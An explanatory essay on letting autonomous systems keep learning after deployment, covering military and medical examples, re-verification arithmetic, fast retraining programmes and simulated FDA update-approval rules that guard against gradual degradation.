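# Limiting how much an autonomous system may learn in the field, and the commander's part in it

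## What it means for a system to keep learning after it enters use

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little or no direction from a person while it works. Examples include pilotless aircraft, driverless cars and the software agents that handle a bank's customer requests. Many of these systems get part of their behaviour from machine learning, in which engineers let an algorithm adjust a model until its outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score, instead of writing every rule by hand. This learning usually stops before the system reaches its users, but some systems are capable of field learning, which means they can keep changing their own behaviour from experience after people have tested them, approved them and put them into use. Field learning can improve a system during use, but the system may then no longer behave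 as it did when it passed the tests.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) is a two-volume study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US Department of Defense. It gives the example of an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat when it lands on a runway. If the aircraft cannot learn, it will land the same way again when given the same airspeed, sensor readings and instruction to land. An aircraft that learns can change its landing settings without an engineer touching the software, so that next time it approaches more slowly, brakes more gradually and uses more runway.

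### Frozen, retrained, or changing in use

Developers ordinarily freeze a model, meaning they stop all further learning, before anyone tests it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the invented example of CodeBot, a coding assistant that is trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Users receive the same model that testers examined, so the test results hold until the developer issues a new version. Most AI agents still work like this. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes agents built on models whose weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) stay fixed in use and change rarely, if at all.

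A frozen model can still improve through retraining between missions. Developers collect data from use, change the model elsewhere, test it and send it back. In the landing case, engineers would read the record of the overheated brakes, choose gentler settings, try them in simulation and on real runways, and then load them into the aircraft. The aircraft benefits from experience without flying on settings that nobody has tested. The drawback is that the brakes may keep overheating until the new version arrives.

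Online learning removes both the delay and the test, because the model changes during the mission. An online version of CodeBot would update its weights whenever a programmer accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion. After six months it would differ from both the model of the first month and the one the evaluators tested.

Safety depends less on when a system changes than on whether anybody tests the changed model before it acts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by which AI agents change themselves into those that work within a task and those that work between tasks. The landing aircraft changes between tasks, because it applies the lesson of one landing to the next. But if it picks the new settings itself and flies on them untested, this is much closer to online learning than to retraining.

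### Learning and reacting

A system can do something new without having learned anything. An aircraft that brakes harder on a short runway because its program contains a rule for short runways is only reacting, since the rule has not changed.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write the system's choice as a = g(s; θ), where s is everything the system senses and has been told to do, a is the action it takes, and θ is whatever it stores that shapes the choice. In a reaction, s changes and a follows, while θ remains as it was. Learning replaces θ with some new θ′, so that the same situation can now lead to a different action: g(s; θ′) ≠ g(s; θ). Tate and colleagues use the same criterion in words when they define learning systems as those whose behaviour on a given set of inputs may change over time, even after fielding. It suggests a practical check: present the same situation twice,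 some weeks apart, and compare. (With a system that has a random element one needs many repetitions, because its actions vary from run to run even when nothing inside it has changed.)

In their appendix on simulation for Tate and colleagues, Don Davis and Don Strausberger use a car engine to distinguish reacting from learning. A controller that sets the mixture of fuel and air from the measured temperature is reacting. If it also records fuel consumption and slowly changes the relation between temperature and mixture to burn less fuel, it is learning, and a tester has to try it at several levels of experience and examine the adjusting algorithm directly. A more advanced controller might review temperature, humidity, pressure and anything else it can measure, and keep refining the algorithm itself. The engine's behaviour can then come to depend on the weather in ways that traditional testing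 would not have revealed. Davis and Strausberger call the plain temperature rule "adaptation", while other engineers use "adaptive" for systems that learn, so the word alone does not show whether a system learns.

Replanning is also different from learning. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, treats planning and learning as separate technologies. A drone that finds its route through a valley blocked and computes another with the same planner has reacted. If it then avoids that valley on every later flight, it has learned. Gao and colleagues likewise require a lasting effect on how the agent acts, and exclude the passing effect of an instruction. An assistant that writes in French for one conversation because the user asked it to has not learned in this sense.

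Some cases are hard to classify. The Defense Science Board mentions a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a small-scale pilotless F-18 adapted to the loss of a wing. Such a controller may retune itself within seconds and drop the new tuning after landing. It has learned according to the notation above, since θ changed, but it hardly meets the test of lasting effect. The cautious course is to count this as learning, because until it lands the aircraft is flying on settings that nobody examined in advance.

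### What can change

Experience can alter several parts of a system, and some are easier to overlook than others.

- Numerical parameters, such as the brake pressure and approach speed of the landing aircraft, or the millions of weights in a neural network.
- Thresholds, the values at which a fixed rule comes into force. If the aircraft eases off its brakes at a certain temperature, moving that one number alters every hot landing.
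- Plans, when the system keeps a route or procedure that worked and uses it again.
- Stored memories: records of past events, or written lessons, that the system consults before it acts.
- The learning rule itself, meaning how much weight one experience carries, what counts as success, or which algorithm does the adjusting.

*Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems* is a 2019 briefing by Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo for the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research consortium that works on defence problems. It classifies systems mainly by whether their parameters or their algorithm can change in use. A system is "fixed" if it goes into the field as trained, "semi-mutable" if it updates its parameters on new data but keeps its algorithm, and "mutable" if its algorithm may change too.

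For AI agents Gao and colleagues give a fuller inventory. They write the whole agent as Π, made up of its underlying models, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. After each task an update rule f takes the present agent, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r it received, and returns a changed agent:

Π_{j+1} = f(Π_j, τ_j, r_j)

Testers examine Π_0, but after a hundred tasks the users have Π_100, which depends on what those tasks were. Two aircraft of the same type posted to different bases would therefore come to behave differently. If the update rule f can also change, the rule in use may no longer be the one that engineers carefully tested.

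A system whose weights are frozen can still learn if it has a memory it can write to. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory service for AI agents, tested this on a benchmark of 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking. The model's weights never changed, but after each attempt the agent received feedback and wrote a short rule, "when this happens, do that", into an external store that it could search on later attempts. When the feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong, the agent's success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it was also given the correct solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. The agent met the same tasks again, up to four times each, so part of the gain is plain recall of an answer it had been given. Even so, the same request now led to different actions, which is what matters here. A second model also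 did better with the store the first had built than it had without one, so the learned behaviour could be moved between models.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because an engineer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. This difference matters, but it concerns how easily a change can be undone, and the system's behaviour changes in both cases. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling language-model systems in use, also warns against treating all continual learning as a matter of changing weights, and describes a memory with no policy governing it as "uncontrolled persistence". The two kinds of change can also interact. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that further training of the weights can refine how an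 agent uses the experience it has retained. Field learning therefore includes changes to memory as well as to weights.

### What the tests covered

Before a system enters use, its developers and testers must verify and validate it. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, for example that an aircraft stops within the stated distance with its brakes below the stated temperature. Validation shows that the system does what its users need, which may include landing on the short strips they fly from. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification is wrong.

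SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* describes validation as a collection of knowledge that builds confidence. Validation does not prove that nothing will go wrong. Tate and colleagues break the case for a system into an explicit claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that an aircraft can stop on any runway longer than 800 metres. The evidence would be test landings, simulations, design analysis and perhaps a record of past service. The argument would be the reasons for expecting those results to hold for landings that nobody has tried. The whole case applies only to the approved version, meaning the exact software, parameters, thresholds and memory contents on the day of approval. If the developers keep a copy of that version, they can revert to it if the learned one proves less dependable.

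An example with invented numbers shows how the landing aircraft's behaviour can depart from that of its approved version. Suppose it touches down at v = 60 metres per second and slows at a steady a = 3 metres per second squared. It stops in v²/2a, or 600 metres, over 20 seconds. If it eases the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the brakes absorb the same energy over 30 seconds. They take in heat at two-thirds of the old average rate and have longer to shed it, so the change is a sensible response to overheating. But gentler braking also lengthens the roll to 900 metres, and testers cleared the aircraft for 800-metre runways on the basis of a 600-metre stop.

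Approaching more slowly also helps, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A touchdown speed one-tenth lower leaves the brakes about 19 per cent less energy to absorb and, with the gentler braking, shortens the stop from 900 metres to 729. But it also brings the aircraft closer to its stalling speed, below which the wings cannot hold it up. An aircraft that used to approach at 1.3 times its stalling speed, a common margin, would now approach at 1.17 times, and a gust it could have withstood at the tested speed might make it stall.

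On a long runway in calm air, the learned landing is probably better than the approved one, but the test evidence does not cover it. Testing each new setting by itself would not be enough either, because the effect of one depends on the others. With the gentler braking, the aircraft can stop on an 800-metre runway at the lower speed but overruns it at the higher speed.

### The people who answer for it

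The approving authority, the commander and the operator share responsibility for such a system. The approving authority clears it for use. Tate and colleagues imagine a body that would license a system for stated missions and surroundings, much as a driver's licence covers certain vehicles. Some US organisations already come close to this role. IDA notes that groups such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group operate essentially as certifying bodies, though their work is poorly integrated with development and other testing. The commander is responsible for the mission and chooses where, when and for what purpose to use the system. The operator is at the controls or the screen while it runs. For a medical device used in a hospital, the regulator, the head of department and the clinician have roughly the same roles.

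The approving authority, the commander and the operator know different things. The approving authority has the test evidence, but gathered it earlier and somewhere else. The commander knows that tonight's runway is short and wet, but may be unable to judge what the aircraft has learned since its last inspection. The operator may be the first to notice that the aircraft is landing differently, but be unable to see which setting changed.

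Commanders are used to setting related limits. According to the Defense Science Board, planning before a mission can include specifying how much authority to delegate to the machine and what bounds to place on its actions. But bounding a system's actions does not limit its learning. A commander could forbid landings on anything shorter than 1,000 metres, and the aircraft could comply while changing everything else about how it lands.

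Sitterle and colleagues listed "How much learning?" among their questions about systems in the field. They then asked, about a system that adjusts itself there, "do we really want this to be automated?" For the aircraft with the hot brakes, the answer could be yes on one runway and no on the next. It remains to be settled who decides how much learning to allow, and on what evidence.

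## What is gained by learning in the field

Letting a system learn after approval weakens the evidence on which people approved it, so learning must bring a benefit that makes up for this. The usual arguments for learning start from the weaknesses of systems that cannot learn. *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2012) describes the common practice of scripting, in which a person decides beforehand what the machine will do in every state it may meet. Its hypothetical example is an anti-piracy patrol whose script assumes one pirate at a time. The patrol works less well when two appear, because its designers never considered that case. Pirates can also study the patrol and change their tactics to evade it. If the owner adds vehicles, engineers may have to redesign the script, because they wrote it for a team of a certain size.

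These problems remain if a frozen neural network replaces the script, because an opponent can study any fixed behaviour. Updating a frozen network also causes delay. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, argue that autonomous vehicles will have to adapt in use, because otherwise somebody must return them to a laboratory whenever the surroundings or the opponent change significantly. They note that human crews adapt while deployed.

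### A patrol simulation

Lange and colleagues also ran an experiment in which seven simulated vehicles patrolled a square area and tried to detect threats that appeared at random along its edges. One team followed a scripted search. The other used a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from multiagent HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks and works out each vehicle's behaviour from its position in the team. When the team is enlarged, the method only has to generate a policy for each new position.

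The experimenters then changed the task in two ways. In one variation the threats came from only two of the four sides, chosen at random, which made the attacks there denser. In the other the threats came from all four sides again, but the team grew to eleven vehicles. Each policy ran 100 times on each variation, with these average numbers of missed threats:

| Task | Scripted policy | Learned policy |
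|---|---|---|
| Seven vehicles, threats from four sides (the training task) | 2.37 | 2.47 |
| Seven vehicles, threats from two sides | 7.98 | 3.94 |
| Eleven vehicles, threats from four sides | 2.32 | 0 |

The learned policy and the script showed no statistically significant difference in performance on the training task. When the attackers changed their tactics, the script's misses more than tripled, while the learned policy's rose by about 60 per cent. With four extra vehicles, the learned policy missed nothing, but the script hardly improved.

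This is good evidence that a learned policy can cope with change better than a script, but not that it helps to learn in the field. The learned policy was trained beforehand, on the first task only, and stayed fixed during the tests. Lange and colleagues measured generalisation, meaning how well a policy performs in situations absent from its training. In the notation introduced earlier, s changed while θ stayed the same. They nevertheless cited the experiment in 2013 while arguing for systems that adapt after deployment. One could as easily conclude that better training before approval removes some of the need for learning afterwards.

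Field learning could still have helped in this experiment. The learned policy missed almost four threats per run when the attacks came from two sides, and a team that noticed the pattern might have moved more vehicles to those sides. A test would have to run the changed task long enough for a policy to learn from it, and compare a policy that updates itself with a frozen copy and with a copy that engineers retrain at intervals. It would also be useful to include a better script, since an engineer who expected attacks from two sides would presumably have written a different one.

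Tablan and colleagues' test of a banking agent comes closer to the evidence needed, because the agent kept learning between attempts and did better than the same model without a memory. But a person could have checked its written rules before the agent used them again, so the test provides less evidence about whether the learning has to take effect unchecked.

### Electronic warfare

The strongest case for learning during a mission comes from electronic warfare, in which each side tries to detect, jam or deceive the other's radio and radar equipment while protecting its own. In *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026), Karen Haigh, a consultant with more than 30 years in embedded AI, compares radio systems with teams of robots and says that in radio "surprise is normal". A robot has perhaps dozens of moving parts to control and works in surroundings that engineers can model fairly well. A radio transceiver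 may have more than a thousand adjustable settings, must decide within milliseconds or less, and constantly meets exceptions.

An aircraft that encounters a radar whose signal is not in its library cannot look up the right jamming technique, and it may not have long to find one. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* quotes Haigh as saying that new emitters can be lethal in less than a minute. In the abstract of a talk on assuring cognitive electronic warfare systems, Haigh concludes that they cannot wait until after the mission to learn, or rely on human supervision to do so. They have to learn from a single observation, using the results of their own actions as feedback.

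The system learns in a loop. It assesses the signal, estimates what each available countermeasure would achieve, and tries one. It then compares the observed effect with the expected one, updates its estimates and chooses again. Most of the estimates are based on little data. Haigh gives an example with six environments and ten options in each (nine countermeasures and doing nothing), where the system has directly measured only some of the sixty combinations. It has to infer the rest from whatever it can observe about each environment.

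A large neural network cannot learn online from one example, so Haigh proposes dividing the work. Before the mission, engineers train a deep network that turns a raw signal x into a list of features, φ(x), and then they freeze it. During the mission only a small final layer changes. In a simple version it gives each class of signal k a score,

score_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

and the class with the highest score wins. The numbers w_k and b_k can change in flight but φ cannot. With 100 features and 20 classes, say, that leaves 2,020 adjustable numbers, where the whole network may have millions. A support vector machine can do the same job. This is an older method that separates two classes by drawing the boundary with the widest gap between the examples nearest to it. It can learn from a single example, according to intersec (2022), and it runs in under a millisecond on the kind of processor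 that a vehicle can carry. This design is already a limit on learning, though a change to the final layer alone can still make the aircraft treat a signal quite differently.

Haigh's argument about timing is hard to fault, because no ground crew can collect data, retrain a model and send it back within a minute. But it applies only to situations that are really new. The aircraft can use a stored technique against a radar it recognises, and can often replan if a known radar turns up in an unexpected place, without learning in either case. Haigh also advises developers to proceed in small steps, since some systems may only need a better understanding of the signals around them. When Shephard Media reported Haigh's remark about lethal emitters, it estimated that airborne jammers of this kind were at least ten years away.

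Quick feedback also makes unsupervised learning plausible in electronic warfare. If the jamming works, the radar may lose track of the aircraft within seconds, and the aircraft may be able to detect this by itself. Many other tasks provide less useful feedback. An underwater vehicle that mistakes a mine for a rock continues its search, and nothing in its own data corrects the mistake.

### How much fast retraining delivers

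Retraining minehunting vehicles used to be slow. In *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024), Pentagon official Doug Beck says that when the Lionfish, an uncrewed underwater vehicle, needed a software update, its operators pulled the software out and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. If that were the only alternative, the case for letting the vehicle learn by itself would be strong.

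The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is meant to shorten the wait for updated models. Its software combines sonar and camera data, tracks how well the detection models perform in the field, and lets the Navy find failures and send out corrected models. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in the autumn of 2023 the Navy cut the time for an update by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy has since awarded a contract of up to $99.7 million to Domino Data Lab, which supplies the main platform. Domino's chief operating officer said that, with the new software, vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week, where it would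 once have taken a year.

The reported gains are not quite consistent. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and delivery to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. If delivery begins only when retraining ends, an update takes 12 days, more than a week but far less than the old 18 months. These figures come from the supplier and measure speed, not how many more mines the vehicles find.

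The Navy has also sought to supplement retraining. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for proposals from small companies, requests algorithms that learn online from human operators' decisions without getting worse at what they could already do. The operator would supply the correction that the vehicle cannot get from its own data.

An AI system can now also be retrained during a mission. At the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii in 2026, two helicopters dropped floating microphones and fed the sound to SensorMAX, an AI system that helps the crew identify submarines. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), when a new sound came up, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopters in flight. The company says the retraining took under five minutes, which doesn't include capturing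 the sound, labelling it or transmitting the update. A company engineer told Janes that the system had cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection of a standard training target, but it is unclear how much of that gain, if any, came from retraining.

SensorMAX falls between retraining and online learning. People choose the labels and update the model elsewhere, as in ordinary retraining, but the new version arrives mid-mission. Lockheed Martin describes a four-step workflow, "capture, label, retrain and deploy", and none of the steps is a test. A model trained on a wrong label could therefore reach the crew within minutes. The crew still makes the identification, which gives some protection, but a system that acted on its own classification would lack that safeguard.

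*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It finds that Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. One example is Zvook, a network of microphones that detects low-flying drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. Every station benefits from what the first few have recorded, which would not happen if each station learned alone.

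The same study describes a change that no amount of learning in the field would have handled well. In 2022 a volunteer team trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north and the front settled down, so vehicles no longer moved freely along the roads and the cameras recorded little of use. The team had to switch to drone footage, in which the angles, resolution and object sizes were all different, so it had to collect and label a new set of data.

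That work has grown a great deal. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a growing collection of 5 million labelled battlefield frames. A detection system trained on it handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 100 companies were training models on combat data through another state platform, Brave1 Dataroom. The ministry does not state how long it takes to get a model trained on new footage onto a drone, so Zvook's week is the better guide to speed.

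All this concerns fairly narrow functions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy on board. So the Ukrainian record shows that retraining works well for recognition software. It does not compare retraining with field learning, and it may be a poor guide to systems that choose their own tactics.

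A rough calculation shows how much field learning could add. Suppose the threat changes every T days, each change defeats the current model, and a corrected model arrives R days later. The model is then up to date for a fraction 1 − R/T of the time, or never if R is as long as T. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* suggests a T of about 90 days. With updates that take six months, the model is always out of date. With updates that take six days, it is up to date 93 per cent of the time, and even instant, faultless learning in the field could add only the remaining 7 points. If the opponent adapts faster and T falls to 10 days, six-day updates keep the model up to date only 40 per cent of the time, and field learning could add up to 60 points.

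The opponent may well speed up. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian firms serving both civilian and military customers also retrain their models continuously. R can also be longer than the engineers' figures suggest, because it includes any time the system is out of reach. An underwater vehicle on a three-week mission may have to finish it with the old model, however quickly engineers on shore produce a new one.

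The calculation also treats every day as equally important. A minehunting force can often wait six days for a better model and search the same water again. But an aircraft that meets an unknown radar may be shot down in the first minute, so an update six days later would help only other aircraft.

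## What learning costs in verification

The faster a system changes, the less anyone can know about the version now in use, because test results directly describe only the version tested. Suppose the aircraft with the hot brakes has made 3,000 safe test landings at its approved settings, then learns to brake more gently. Those results support the new version only if somebody can show that the change doesn't affect what the testers measured. Nobody can show that for stopping distance, because gentler braking alone lengthens the stop from 600 metres to 900.

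Other changes are harder to notice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, and sensible in a forest, but testers would have to find out how the vehicle now behaves on other brown ground. The guidebook calls test results for such a system only a "snapshot".

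Learning can also invalidate mathematical proofs about a system's software. Engineers can sometimes prove that software has a property, for example that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning, instead of testing for it. But Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers may have to redo the proof after any change to the software. They add that testers now have to predict the system "as it might become", as well as assess it as it is today.

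Verification evidence can become invalid even if the system is frozen. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of US workshops, that a safety argument holds only for the surroundings and threats it assumes. If an aircraft moves from dry runways to icy ones, some of its evidence no longer applies, even though the aircraft is unchanged. Some re-verification is therefore needed whether or not the system learns, and the burden of learning is only the re-verification it adds.

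### What testing bodies have said since 2016

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) found the Pentagon's methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Such software's behaviour depends on the order of its experiences, so nobody can test it exhaustively. There may also be no single correct answer to test against, because the software can find a better one with experience. The board thought the Pentagon's procedures made the problem worse by strictly separating tests during development from later tests under realistic conditions. Commercial developers, by contrast, released software in small steps and tested at each step.

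The board recommended testing throughout a system's life, and suggested practising on logistics software, since an expert can quickly judge whether a delivery plan is good. It also wanted strict version control, so that users could return to an earlier version of the software if they disliked how it had changed.

Progress since then has been slow. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, still found fewer mature test methods for software than for hardware, and fewer again for software that improves itself. The Pentagon's operational test office sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study partly about "continuously evolving systems". The office then issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which tells testers to state when and how often developers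 train a model and what re-testing follows. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for it mature. This gap matters because a system that learns in the field from the results of its own actions may well use reinforcement learning.

The 2025 guidebook's section on "dynamic learning" describes the challenges as not yet widespread. It lists nine methods that can help, including continuous testing and monitoring after the system enters use, but does not claim they are sufficient. It also counts excessive testing as a risk, because this could delay a useful learning system or keep it out of service.

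### How many trials a new version needs

The amount of testing depends on how rare a failure has to be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a system failing at rate p would get through all of them at most one time in twenty:

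(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials without a failure, and for a rate below 1 in 10,000 it gives 29,956. Dividing 3 by p is close enough for most purposes. A single failure raises the first figure to about 4,740. Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 trials has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

Serious accidents are much rarer than this, so testing for them takes far longer. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York taxi data to estimate how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it has critical crashes no more often than human drivers. For 95 per cent confidence, it would have to travel 401.4 million miles without a critical crash, which implies a human rate of about one per 134 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars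 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 18 years to cover that distance. Koopman and Wagner call such test lengths optimistic because they rest on the assumption that crashes occur randomly and independently. James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki, in an appendix on formal methods for the Institute for Defense Analyses, conclude that traditional testing cannot by itself give enough confidence for life-critical decisions.

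Suppose every update restarts the count. An aircraft that lands ten times a day needs about 300 days to make 2,995 landings. If it learns something new each week, each version makes only 70 landings, and 70 clean landings rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent. If it changes after every landing, each version makes only one, which, if clean, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Testing ten successive versions to the 1-in-1,000 standard would take 29,950 trials. About as many trials of a single unchanging version would show that it fails less than once in 10,000 landings.

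Simulated trials are far cheaper, but testers must also show that the simulator is accurate. The Defense Science Board recommended running thousands of simulated cases and then checking the extreme ones against the real machine. It complained that some programmes let their models fall out of date as the design changed, a problem that would be harder to avoid with a system that changes its own design in the field. The 2,995 trials also do not cover everything the system may meet. The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook that weather, terrain, traffic and opponents can easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. The trials support a claim about average performance in conditions like those tested, but they may not include a given rare combination.

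### Which evidence survives a change

Restarting verification from scratch is often unnecessary. If the aircraft has changed only its braking, testers need not repeat their work on the radio, provided the two are independent. They can also reuse their scenarios, simulators and measuring equipment, though they have to run the scenarios again.

A system that has learned from a test case may do well on it and badly on others, so reusing test cases is risky. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. A system that learns in the field can also learn from the test itself, so the test may change the system being measured unless testers freeze it first or work on a frozen copy.

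Old results can also count when a change affects only a known share of cases. Suppose 5,990 clean landings have shown that the approved version fails less than once in 2,000. The aircraft then learns new settings that it uses only on hot runways, where it makes one landing in ten. The overall rate will stay below 1 in 1,000 if the new settings fail on fewer than 1 in 200 hot landings:

1/2,000 + (1/10 × 1/200) = 1/1,000

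Showing this takes 598 clean landings on hot runways, about a fifth of the 2,995 needed to test from scratch. (Testers have 95 per cent confidence in each of the two claims, so their confidence in both together may be as low as 90 per cent.) The saving depends on proof that the software uses the old settings everywhere else. It also depends on where the aircraft flies, because a posting to the desert would invalidate the calculation.

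Engineers can seldom reuse old test results after a neural network changes, because a change to the weights can alter the response to any input. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* quotes a warning that subtle changes to a medical system's parameters, which often go unrecognised, "can cause large and costly mistakes". Unless engineers can tell which cases a change affects, they don't know which old results still apply.

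### How often to update

Each re-verification takes resources, so it can be better to save up several lessons and test them together. A simple model shows the trade-off. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual system.

Suppose the system is fully up to date just after an update, and then its losses grow steadily, so that after t hours it is losing d × t per hour. Over an interval of T hours the total loss is dT²/2, which averages dT/2 per hour. (T is now the time between updates, where in the earlier calculation it was the time between changes in the threat.) If each re-verification costs C, testing adds C/T per hour. The average hourly cost is therefore

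dT/2 + C/T

and it is lowest at T = √(2C/d), where the two parts are equal.

With d = 1 and C = 50, the best interval is 10 hours and the cost is 10 per hour. Updating every 5 hours or every 20 hours raises the cost to 12.5 per hour, so a rough guess at the best interval does little harm. If tests fall to a quarter of their cost, the best interval and the hourly cost both halve, to 5 hours and 5 per hour. If the surroundings change four times as fast instead, the best interval also halves, but the hourly cost doubles to 20.

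The model assumes that every update fully repairs the system, that testing takes no time, and that losses build up smoothly, although an opponent's new radar may make what the system has learned useless overnight. Its most serious omission is rare catastrophic failure. The formula counts the burden of testing but not the accidents that testing prevents. If C is set to zero, as if nobody tested anything, continuous updating becomes the best policy and appears to have no downside.

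A crude way to include catastrophes is to suppose that one update in 1,000 contains a fault that testers miss and that causes a loss of 1,000,000. This adds an expected loss of 1,000 to every update, so its full cost is 1,050 instead of 50, and the best interval rises from 10 hours to about 46. The best interval now depends far more on how many faults the test misses than on what the test costs. If testers cut their costs to a quarter by running fewer trials, and twice as many faults get through, the best interval rises to 63 hours.

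Even this version depends on the share of updates that contain such a fault, which nobody is likely to know. By the earlier arithmetic, showing that this share is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 updates without such a fault. Expected loss is also a poor guide for an owner with one aircraft, or for anyone on board.

### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can also make a system much worse even though each one passes its test. Tests on limited data cannot reliably detect small losses. With 200 cases, chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 80 per cent by about 3 points in either direction. Testers therefore often accept a new version if any loss seems to be within a set margin. If the margin is 5 points and each of ten versions is 2 points worse than the one before, all ten may pass while accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 70. Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep".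 It can happen when they compare each new drug with the last one to pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same thing would happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only algorithms that stayed fixed, but it was considering letting manufacturers change them by a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several rules that such a procedure might use.

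The simulated software sorted patients into those with a condition and those without. The simulations measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The rules differed mainly in what they compared the new version with:

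- *Fixed* keeps the first version for ever.
- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Baseline* compares each update with the first version.
- *Reset* compares each update with the version approved most recently.
- *BAC*, for "bad approval count", compares each update with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of wrong approvals within a moving window of time.
- *BABR*, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", works similarly but allows more risk after a version has proved clearly better than its predecessors.

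Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. In another they improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered, and in a third the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on more data. The average sensitivities, in per cent, were:

| Rule | Worsening proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | More training data, average over the run |
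|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Blind | no useful information | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

Bio-creep is clearest under Reset when the proposed updates get worse. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two, so every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine updates over 200 rounds and ended about seven points below the original on both measures. BAC and BABR avoided most of this loss because they compare each new version with all its approved predecessors, so the total decline on a measure cannot exceed one margin unless a test result is wrong.

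Always comparing updates with the original version does not solve the problem either. Once the software had improved well beyond that version, Baseline allowed it to get worse again, and the software ended with only about half the gain that Reset, BAC and BABR kept. Caution can also slow improvement. When the updates were mostly good, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent sensitivity, but Blind got there sooner and averaged almost ten points more than BAC over the run.

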